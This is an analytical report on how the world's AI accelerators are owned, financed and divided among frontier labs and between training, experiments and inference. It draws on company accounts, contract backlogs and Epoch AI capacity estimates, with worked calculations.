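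Leases that have not started do not appear on the balance sheet, though companies disclose large ones in the notes. Nvidia, for example, rents data centers and cloud capacity as well as selling the hardware inside them. In July 2026 it had committed $25 billion to data-center leases that had not begun, mainly for designing and testing its products. It had also committed $29 billion to cloud services, which it uses to develop software for self-driving cars and its own open models, including the Nemotron language models. Nvidia therefore rents back some of its own chips to make models. Its accounts give only the general purpose of these contracts and don't divide the money between training and other work.

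No hyperscaler publishes a breakdown of its accelerators by use, and accounting rules don't require one. Companies must classify assets by what they are and results by line of business, so a chip counts as "servers and network equipment" whether it is used to train a model or recommend videos. Its use may change several times while it remains in the accounts. A cloud company that rents out whole servers may not know what its customers use them for, and would have commercial reasons not to disclose it if it did.

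The buyers know how they divide the chips among their own departments. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in January 2026 that Azure would have grown by more than 40%, instead of 39%, if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs it had installed in the previous two quarters. Some had gone to Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, and to its research teams. Hood's comparison shows that Microsoft can trace the allocation, but she did not say how many chips each group received.

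Alphabet, Google's parent company, comes closer to reporting the cost of model development. It reports the development costs of its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", separately from the results of its advertising and cloud businesses. The category includes computing and salaries, as well as corporate costs unrelated to AI. Its total would be an upper limit on the cost of developing Google DeepMind's general models if Alphabet assigned all the relevant computing to it.

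### The backlog that labs owe

Cloud companies also report contracted backlog (formally, remaining performance obligations), which is revenue that customers have committed to but the company has not yet earned. A few large contracts with labs now make up a substantial part of this backlog and are among the best public evidence of which companies intend to use the hardware.

Microsoft's disclosure is the clearest. In January 2026 it reported a commercial backlog of $625 billion and said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of it, or roughly $281 billion. The other companies gave no such percentage, but we can compare their totals with the contracts that they had announced or the press had reported by then.

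| Company | Contracted backlog | Announced or reported commitment | Commitment as a share of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $625 billion (December 2025) | OpenAI, about $281 billion | 45% |
| Oracle | $523 billion (November 2025) | OpenAI, about $300 billion | up to 57% |
| Amazon Web Services | $244 billion (December 2025) | OpenAI, $38 billion | up to 16% |
| Google Cloud | $240 billion (December 2025) | Anthropic, "tens of billions" | not disclosed |
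| CoreWeave | $56 billion (September 2025) | OpenAI, up to $22.4 billion | up to 40% |

The Oracle amount comes from a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report. The percentages for Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave assume that OpenAI's whole contract with each company was still in the backlog. On that assumption, OpenAI owed these five companies about $640 billion, or 38% of their combined backlog of nearly $1.7 trillion. Anthropic's contracts would add to the labs' total. Besides its agreement with Google, Anthropic committed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft.

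However, a customer's share of backlog can differ from its share of chips. The contracts vary in length, some running for seven years or more, and much of the hardware they cover did not exist when the companies signed them. Backlog also overrepresents labs, because a lab that needs a whole data center signs a long contract in advance, while an insurance company may pay each month for what it used. Most of Google's and Meta's own use isn't in anyone's backlog. The same capacity may also appear twice, if a hyperscaler has promised it to a lab and an AI cloud has promised it to the hyperscaler.

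The contracts also leave open what the hardware will be used for. OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft covers whatever OpenAI chooses to run, including training and answering ChatGPT users. A backlog figure can therefore be evidence that labs will use a large part of the hardware, but not that they will use it for training.

### Research or cost of revenue

A lab that rents its computing records the bill as an ordinary expense, split by function on the income statement. Computing for experiments and training goes under research and development, while computing used to serve paying customers goes under cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing what the company sells. A lab normally expenses training costs when they occur, even if the resulting model earns money for another year, because US accounting rules treat most research spending that way.

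A lab that owns its hardware has to divide depreciation instead of rent in the same way. If the lab in the example above had bought the accelerator for $42,000 and kept the hours the same, it would record $4,200 a year under research and development and $2,800 under cost of revenue, plus electricity and other running costs.

This division resembles the one between development compute and inference, and a lab's audited accounts would be better evidence of that split than most outside estimates. But the categories do not match exactly. When a lab uses a finished model to write training data, or its engineers use the model to write code for the next one, the chips are performing inference but the cost belongs under research. The cost of serving free chatbot users is harder to classify. A lab might treat it as a cost of revenue, because it sells the same product to others, or partly as marketing,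 because it hopes to turn free users into subscribers. The choice would change the lab's reported margin even if its chips did the same work.

Research and development also includes researchers' salaries and share awards, which can be very large at a frontier lab, so the whole line would overstate spending on development compute. An income statement is useful here only if a note gives the computing cost within each heading. Even then, research and development would combine final training runs with the experiments that led to them, because accounting rules do not distinguish between the two.

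### Chips that Nvidia and AMD never sell

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do not appear in Nvidia's or AMD's revenue. Google and Amazon pay other companies to help develop and manufacture the chips, and mostly install them in their own data centers. They record what they paid as capital expenditure, combined with their other capital spending. If they rent the chips to a lab, they record the rent as cloud revenue, which they don't break down by type of chip.

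Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia supplied a little over 60% of the computing power of the AI chips sold by the companies Epoch tracks, and that Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest. Calculating the share of accelerators used to train frontier models from Nvidia's and AMD's sales alone would therefore leave out a large part of the world's accelerators, including many of those used by Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

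Spending figures make the in-house chips look less important than they are, because Amazon and Google don't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. On You and colleagues' estimates of Trainium2's cost and relative speed, one H100e of it costs Amazon about

4,000 ÷ 0.66 ≈ $6,100

That is less than a third of the price of an H100, so a company that relies on chips it designs itself can have a larger share of computing power than of capital expenditure.

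Ownership of these chips is also a poor guide to their use. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as on Nvidia GPUs. Its October 2025 agreement with Google gave it access to up to one million TPUs. A table of owners would list most of those chips under Google, whose own lab competes with Anthropic.

TPUs have also begun to reach buyers outside Google. Broadcom, which helps Google develop the chips, said in December 2025 that Anthropic had placed orders worth $21 billion for complete racks of them. Any count based on Nvidia, AMD and Google's rentals would miss that revenue, because it goes to Broadcom. Broadcom's statement is also a more direct record than a cloud contract, because it names a frontier lab as the customer for a specific kind of accelerator.

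### Nvidia as investor and guarantor

Nvidia increasingly finances the companies that use its chips. In the quarter to April 2026, it invested $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds. Some of the money went to AI model makers that Nvidia says "may indirectly purchase or use our products in the cloud". By late July, it held $99 billion of equity investments and had promised another $25 billion. According to secwatch.observer, it announced in November 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

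The $99 billion includes gains in the value of the shares, so not all of it could have come back to Nvidia as orders. Nvidia also doesn't divide the figure between model makers and other companies. It spent $42.4 billion in cash on shares in the first half of fiscal 2027, compared with $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier. The $42.4 billion equals 24% of its revenue for the half-year, but the proportion of sales that its investments helped pay for could be far lower.

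In the largest single commitment, Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a data-center campus in Pike County, Ohio. The guarantee covers only part of those payments. The leases run for 20 years and cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment in nine phases, the first of which Nvidia expects in its fiscal year 2029. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. Nvidia pays if OpenAI defaults in certain ways, and the guarantees end if OpenAI obtains a high enough credit rating.

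Nvidia explains in the same report that it believes AI clouds and model makers want more computing for training and inference than they can finance, because they lack the credit ratings to sign long-term data center contracts. The guarantee covers the land, power and building but not the accelerators, which somebody still has to buy. Whichever company owns the accelerators will record that purchase in its accounts, while OpenAI records the lease.

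Nvidia's support for AI clouds makes the clouds' backlog harder to interpret. Under agreements worth $36 billion in July 2026, an AI cloud buys Nvidia's hardware and Nvidia promises to rent the resulting capacity, typically for six years. The cloud can take capacity back and sell it to another customer at a better price, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. A start-up, a government or a model developer may therefore end up using chips that were first contracted to Nvidia.

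The mostly-benign claim is strongest as a defense when the seller supplies a general market and has no particular connection with the disputed use. These arrangements give Nvidia such a connection with frontier labs. It owns stakes in model makers and has guaranteed payments for one of them, so it has some knowledge of their plans and a financial interest in their success. The arrangements don't establish what fraction of Nvidia's chips those customers use.

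## What share of the world's AI computing power do frontier labs use?

At the end of 2025 the five frontier labs used about 6.1 million H100e, or roughly 38% of the AI computing power then in operation. That counts everything they did with the chips, including serving customers. The true share was probably between a third and a half. This range is hard to narrow because Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips between their AI labs and their other businesses.

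### Estimates for the five labs

Sales records and owners' accounts give little information about who uses a chip, so Epoch AI based its estimates on evidence about the labs themselves. It published rough totals in its May 2026 newsletter and separate estimates with ranges in September, which *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) summarizes. The evidence varies by lab and includes disclosures of electrical power, reported spending on cloud computing, and studies of particular data centers.

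| Lab, December 2025 | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figure for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
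| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Capacity of its data centers |
| Sum of medians | 6.13 | | |

The intervals come from Monte Carlo models. For each uncertain input, such as the delay before new chips start running, the researchers choose a range of plausible values. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the lab's capacity, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and 90% of the results fall inside the interval. The intervals are no more reliable than the chosen ranges, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some of these ranges involve guesswork.

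### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's documentation describes the three steps for converting the 2025 figure into H100e.

Epoch AI first interprets OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts, or 1,900 megawatts. It thinks this is most likely IT power, the peak draw of the servers and networking without the cooling. It allows a 10% chance that OpenAI meant the power of whole facilities, in which case the computers would have had less. It also allows for rounding and a small error in OpenAI's count. These adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving a central estimate of 1,950 megawatts.

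The second step is to work out how much computing a megawatt supports. A server with H100s or H200s draws 1,275 watts per GPU, and other IT equipment adds about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. So one megawatt can run about 690 H100e of the older chips or 1,210 H100e of the newer ones.

The last step is to estimate the mix of chips, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling at the time, after a delay for installation. For the end of 2025 this gives about 148 H100s and H200s for every 100 Blackwell chips. Such a group of 248 chips would have the following power draw and capacity:

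148 × 1,453 + 100 × 2,090 ≈ 424,000 watts

148 × 1 + 100 × 2.53 = 401 H100e

That is about 945 H100e per megawatt, so 1,950 megawatts would support 1.84 million H100e. The full model also includes some A100s, an older chip that does less computing per watt, and its estimate is 1.74 million.

OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on the estimate from power. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimated its rate of spending at the end of the year and divided that by typical rental prices to get 1.64 million H100e, very close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate was 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

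The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because the power figure comes from a competitor. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to computing power using an average of 865 H100e per megawatt. It assumes that about half of the capacity went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which supply less computing per watt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

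Anthropic's reported spending of $6.8 billion in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its power capacity in the memo was nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and its chips may also have been cheaper. Chip counts support a total of around a million H100e or more. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which reportedly serves Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips. At 0.66 H100e each, one million would supply 660,000 H100e, not counting Anthropic's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs.

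SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because its parent, SpaceX, has described what it installed at the two Colossus sites near Memphis. Those sites held about 554,000 H100e, and smaller sites and rented capacity probably added about 60,000. Epoch AI's documentation now gives a slightly higher median of 635,000, and includes a one-in-three chance that another part of Colossus 2 was already running. Using that figure would raise the five-lab total by 0.3%.

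### How Google and Meta divide their chips

The estimates for DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the weakest of the five. Google and Meta own many accelerators, but neither has said how many its lab can use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, mostly TPUs, or about a quarter of the world's total. The model for DeepMind assumes that 69% of this capacity, or 3.42 million H100e, was running at the end of 2025. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but did not specify whether this share was measured by power, money or computing speed.

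It would be a mistake to give the cloud half to outside customers and the other half to DeepMind. The cloud half includes chips that Google rents to companies such as Anthropic, but also those that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. The internal half includes DeepMind's research and the Gemini chatbot, along with advertising, maps, translation and other products. Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

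0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

46% × 3.42 million ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The 35% is inferred from Google's market position. Google seems to sell less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI does, so serving Gemini to businesses probably took less than a million of the roughly two million H100e in the cloud half.

One clue to the size of the internal half is the $16.8 billion that Alphabet spent in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which include its general AI development along with other costs. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, so the two efforts may have been similar in size. DeepMind might have had more computing power for its money, because Google's own TPUs probably cost it much less than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia chips.

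SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone uses about 40% of Google's computing capacity. This is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because if half of the capacity serves the cloud business and 40% goes to training, only 10% remains for the Gemini chatbot, search, advertising and everything else. Either the 40% is too high or the two figures measure different things. Epoch AI considers it plausible that DeepMind uses anywhere from a third to two-thirds of Google's total.

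Meta has no large cloud business, but it uses accelerators for the recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. These systems are also large neural networks, and they support an advertising business that earns more than $200 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 1.72 million were running. Epoch attributes about 52% of the running chips, or 0.9 million H100e, to Meta Superintelligence Labs, and adds roughly 0.1 million for capacity that Meta rented.

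Meta's own statements barely constrain the 52% figure. Early in 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its "core business", which includes recommenders. Frontier AI could still have received more than half of the chips, because capital expenditure also pays for things unrelated to AI. Suppose AI took 70% of Meta's spending and the core business took 51%. The 30% unrelated to AI would all count as core business, leaving 21% for recommenders. Generative AI would then have 49% of the total, or 70% of the AI spending.

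Meta also made its statement before it began hiring heavily for the new lab in mid-2025. Around that time, industry analysts guessed that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Epoch AI puts the lab's share between 33% and about 80%.

Much of the uncertainty in the total comes from these two unknown splits. The five labs would have had about 5.3 million H100e if DeepMind and Meta's lab were both at the low end of their ranges, and about 7.3 million if both were at the high end.

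### The labs' share of the world total

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI computing power from sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports as its evidence, and covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Dividing the labs' capacity by Epoch AI's world totals gives these shares:

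| World total, end of 2025 | Million H100e | OpenAI's share | Five labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 | 9% | 31% |
| Running, if installation takes one quarter | 16 | 11% | 38% |
| Running, if installation takes two quarters | 12 | 15% | 51% |

The 51% in the last row seems to conflict with the May newsletter, in which Epoch AI wrote that the five labs probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. But the world total behind the 51% assumes that chips are installed after a delay of two quarters, while the estimates for DeepMind and Meta assume a typical delay of about one. Using the longer delay for Google's and Meta's chips too would mean fewer of them were running, which would lower the 51%.

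At two quarters, Epoch AI's models imply that about 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's were in operation. DeepMind would then have about 1.26 million H100e and Meta's lab 0.84 million. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly change, because they come from power capacity, and Epoch AI observed SpaceXAI's data centers directly. The five-lab total would fall to about 5.6 million:

5.6 ÷ 12 ≈ 47%

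When the same installation delay applies to both the labs' computing power and the world total, the median estimates of the labs' share stay below half. The share could still have reached about 55% if installation was slow and DeepMind and Meta's lab were both near the top of their ranges. With a delay of three months, even the top of both ranges gives 46%.

A delay of one quarter also looks more realistic. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to put delivered hardware to work, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The full delay is somewhat longer, because Nvidia often records a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, which still has to build the machines. Overheating also delayed many GB200 systems for months in early 2025.

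Delays also vary from chip to chip, and using an average delay can undercount the chips in operation when sales are growing fast. If two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start immediately, treating every chip as a year late would miss a third of the latest year's sales, which are the largest of any year. Correcting for this would raise the count and lower the labs' share.

Shares of ownership look very different from shares of use. The five largest American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, including much of what the frontier labs use.

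### What the five-lab total leaves out

OpenAI's power figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks these chips could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, or about 0.44 million H100e. Including that much would raise the five labs' share of the 16 million H100e from 38% to 41%. Anthropic's total already includes the equivalent capacity, about 10% of its computing in 2025, because Anthropic pays for it.

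Microsoft's chips belong in any count of the hardware that runs frontier models, but leaving them out makes sense when measuring how much hardware could go into frontier training. OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from these sales since April 2026, and it cannot move the chips to research because it does not control them.

Chinese labs are also missing, although the world total includes the chips they use. Their capacity is probably well below that of the leading American labs. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to computing power, because a lab with a rich parent company can run far more chips than its sales would pay for.

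Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But one site is weak evidence of how much computing power Chinese labs have in total, particularly if they also use Nvidia chips.

Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own large models. Epoch AI considers these efforts less mature than Google's or Meta's and doesn't know how much computing power they use, though it could be a lot given the companies' size.

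Each million H100e from any of the omitted groups would add about six percentage points to the frontier share of the 16 million total. To raise that share to half, these groups would together need about 1.9 million H100e, more than OpenAI had at the time. That is possible, but it would require much more computing power than Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models.

The total arguably includes some work that is not frontier AI. The figures for DeepMind and Meta's lab cover basic research, and Epoch AI has no firm rule for separating frontier work from image and video models.

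### After December 2025

Epoch AI's estimates for all five labs stop at December 2025, and the world's stock of AI computing power has grown a lot since then. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would have grown to about 32 million by mid-2026, and a lab would have needed 60% more capacity just to keep its share. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than any of the five labs used at the end of 2025.

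SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's documentation. After Anthropic rented Colossus 1, roughly 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI, nearly twice what it had in December. The rental changed the two labs' individual totals but not the five labs' combined total. SpaceX then agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs, probably about 280,000 H100e, to Google starting in October.

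Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100e from Colossus 1 and probably another 200,000 from the expansion of Project Rainier in the first half of 2026. Those two additions would bring its total to nearly 1.7 million, not counting its part of Colossus 2 or anything else it rented.

Anthropic's spending rose even faster. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Of that, it spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), which leaves $3.3 billion for the first. In the third quarter, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

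Three times the spending probably buys less than three times as many chips, since rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 and Anthropic may have paid a premium for Colossus. Power capacity would be a better guide, but only forecasts are available for late 2026. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, roughly three times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 and about four times Anthropic's.

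## How is computing power divided between training, experiments and inference?

OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between development and serving users in 2025, and Anthropic spent more than half of its computing budget on development in the first half of 2026. Final training runs take up only a small part of development compute, about a tenth at OpenAI in 2024. The evidence for the whole market is much weaker. Nvidia's estimate that inference accounted for about 40% of its data-center revenue dates from 2024, and other published percentages cover only part of the market or come without a definition of training.

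### What a final training run costs

Labs rarely say what a final training run cost, so Denain and Wu calculated it for three companies and compared it with each company's total spending on development compute. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed this spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For the third, OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

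The calculation starts with the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Processing one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight the model uses. Training on a token takes about six per weight, because training also involves calculating how to adjust each weight. Pre-training therefore takes roughly six times the number of weights used per token, multiplied by the number of tokens.

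Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. The division gives chip-hours because 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For most models, the calculation uses the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. The calculation assumes utilization of 15% to 35% in pre-training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

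Grok 4, a model that xAI released in 2025, is not in the study, but it shows what the formula gives at frontier scale. Epoch AI puts its training at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, the result is:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 560 million chip-hours

560 million × $2 ≈ $1.1 billion

A cluster of 300,000 H100s would need about 78 days to train this model. The cost falls to $0.6 billion at 35% utilization and $1.50 per H100-hour, and rises to $2.8 billion at 15% utilization and $3.00 per H100-hour. The cost of one model could vary almost fivefold even if the number of operations were known exactly.

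Denain and Wu dealt with this uncertainty by drawing 50,000 random combinations of the inputs. In each draw, they applied the same utilization and price to all the models so that errors would not cancel out across models. They matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, since companies pay for computing months before a release.

| Company | Period of spending | Development compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
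|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's 12.3% may be too high, since its disclosed spending on research computing covers only payments to outside suppliers, not its own hardware.

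The study is also inconsistent about utilization during reinforcement learning, which it puts at 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Using the lower range would at least double the estimated cost of reinforcement learning. However, the conclusion that final runs are a minority of development spending can hold despite errors of this size. If OpenAI's final runs had cost three times the estimate, they would still have taken less than 30% of its development compute.

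Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, and the gap could be wide. Suppose final runs achieve 30% of peak speed and all other development work achieves 15%. Final runs that take 9.6% of the spending would then perform about 18% of the operations:

(9.6 × 30) ÷ (9.6 × 30 + 90.4 × 15) ≈ 18%

These utilization figures are invented, but they show why a share of spending should not be read as a share of calculations.

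Only one of the three companies is a frontier lab, and its figure is for 2024. Denain and Wu suggest why frontier labs might spend a smaller proportion on final runs than their followers do. A company that is behind can skip many experiments by learning from others which ideas work, or by training on the outputs of better models. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Z.ai fits less well, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to confirm the explanation, but if it is right, OpenAI's 9.6% is a better guide to the other frontier labs than MiniMax's 22.6%.

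Grok 4 allows a rough estimate for a second frontier lab, SpaceXAI. The lab had about 620,000 H100e at the end of 2025, enough for 5.4 billion chip-hours in a year. Grok 4's final training run, estimated above at 560 million chip-hours, would be about 10% of that. The share of 2025 capacity was probably higher, because the lab had fewer chips earlier in the year, and Grok 4 was not its only model. Even so, a final run of this size would have left most of the lab's capacity for other work.

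### Development and serving at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2024 OpenAI spent about twice as much on development compute as on serving users. Its audited accounts put the cost of revenue at $2.65 billion that year, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. If all of that paid for computing, development's share of the two was:

5 ÷ (5 + 2.65) ≈ 65%

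The true share would be higher if the cost of revenue included other expenses, and lower if OpenAI recorded some of the cost of serving free users under another heading.

By 2025, computing had shifted toward serving users and was split roughly evenly between serving and development, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's accounts are consistent with this shift, since its cost of revenue grew 2.8-fold in 2025 while its research and development spending grew about 2.5-fold. But they also suggest that development may still have had the larger share. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, and that its cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. If the Microsoft payments and the cost of revenue were entirely for computing, development made up about 59% of their total. Research computing from other suppliers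 would raise that share, and any costs of serving free users recorded outside the cost of revenue would lower it.

Serving a popular model can soon take as much computing power as training it did. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as processing one for a user, so pre-training a model on 20 trillion tokens takes about as many operations as processing 60 trillion for users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The comparison is approximate because employees may use models of several sizes and providers save work by storing text they have already processed.

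According to Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. This figure is a total, and applying the 2025 split to it would be a guess.

Anthropic's figures are more recent and show no shift toward serving. In 2025 it spent about $4.1 billion (60%) on training and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures that Epoch AI took from reporting by The Information. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on computing, according to Downing's report on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to prepare for going public. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers.

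Serving thus fell from about 40% of Anthropic's computing bill to less than a third while its revenue was growing fast. Annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how a lab divides its chips, because the lab can charge more for each token, serve tokens more efficiently, or spend its new income on research. The drop is less certain than it looks, because the 2025 figures rest on press reports and the 2026 figures on a company filing, and the two may not classify internal use in the same way.

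### The overlap between development and inference

Many of the chips that labs use for development run inference. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Huang described four phases of the AI life cycle: preparing data, some of it synthetic; pre-training; post-training; and "agentic inference", in which models carry out tasks. Models produce outputs during data preparation and post-training as well as agentic inference, so it helps to distinguish the type of computation from its purpose.

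| Activity | What the chips do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Training | Development |
| Reinforcement learning | Inference, then training | Development |
| Writing synthetic data | Inference | Development |
| Running coding agents for the lab's researchers | Inference | Development |
| Answering customers | Inference | Serving users |

Suppose a lab spends 50 of every 100 chip-hours on serving users and 50 on development, and its models generate text during 20 of the development hours. Inference then takes up 70% of its chip-hours and development 50%, because those 20 hours count toward both. Both figures are accurate, but they give very different impressions of how much the lab invests in its next model. For the mostly-benign claim, the purpose of the chip-hours matters more than whether the chips are running training or inference.

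Generating text also keeps chips occupied without using much of their arithmetic speed. Epoch AI works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The chips first process a user's whole prompt at once, and their arithmetic speed is the limit. Then they write the answer one token at a time, and for each token they have to read the weights, about 500 gigabytes, from memory. The reading alone takes about 0.9 milliseconds:

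500 gigabytes ÷ 576,000 gigabytes per second ≈ 0.9 milliseconds

Reading the model's weights from memory once can serve many users, so the rack becomes more efficient as more people use it at the same time. Epoch AI calculates that, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, memory remains the bottleneck until there are about 870 simultaneous users. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of token-by-token generation, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for it than for pre-training. Inference and reinforcement learning will therefore account for a smaller share of operations than of chip-hours.

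Labs also run finished models to help with their own research. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently been doubling about every month. Those prices may be well above what it costs to run the chips, and growth this fast can't last long. If researchers' agents come to use a large part of a lab's capacity, the lab could report rapid growth in inference that doesn't come from customers.

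Chips can switch between purposes within a day. A lab that needs 100 chips to serve users at the busiest hour may need only 65 on average, and it can use the other 35 for experiments or reinforcement learning while demand is low. A record of chip-hours could therefore give quite a different split from a list of the clusters assigned to each team. Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak times and encouraged them to work at other hours, which would leave less capacity idle overnight.

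Some hardware is less flexible. Nvidia has begun selling racks of Groq 3 chips, which are designed for very fast inference, and Huang described many of the chips that cloud companies and labs design for themselves as specific to inference. Sales of such chips could set a minimum for inference's share of output. But Huang expects the "vast majority" of data centers to use only Nvidia's general-purpose Vera Rubin racks, whose sales set no such minimum.

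### Nvidia's 40% estimate

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated on the company's February 2024 earnings call that about 40% of data-center revenue in the past year had been for AI inference. She gave the same estimate in May for the previous four quarters, and in August she raised it to more than 40%.

Besides frontier training, the other 60% included sales to companies that trained recommender systems, speech models or models for drug discovery, and to scientific users with no connection to frontier labs. When an analyst asked about the inference figure in February 2024, Huang said it was probably too low and talked about recommender systems, which were moving from ordinary processors to GPUs. Nvidia's inference figure therefore included these systems as well as chatbots.

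Nvidia was also estimating how its customers intended to use the chips, and it did not publish its method. It may have good information about large customers, because it helps to design their clusters. But a customer that bought chips for training in 2023 could have been using them to serve a chatbot a year later, and the revenue estimate would not have changed. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in a high estimate for inference, because investors worried at the time that demand would fall once labs had trained their models.

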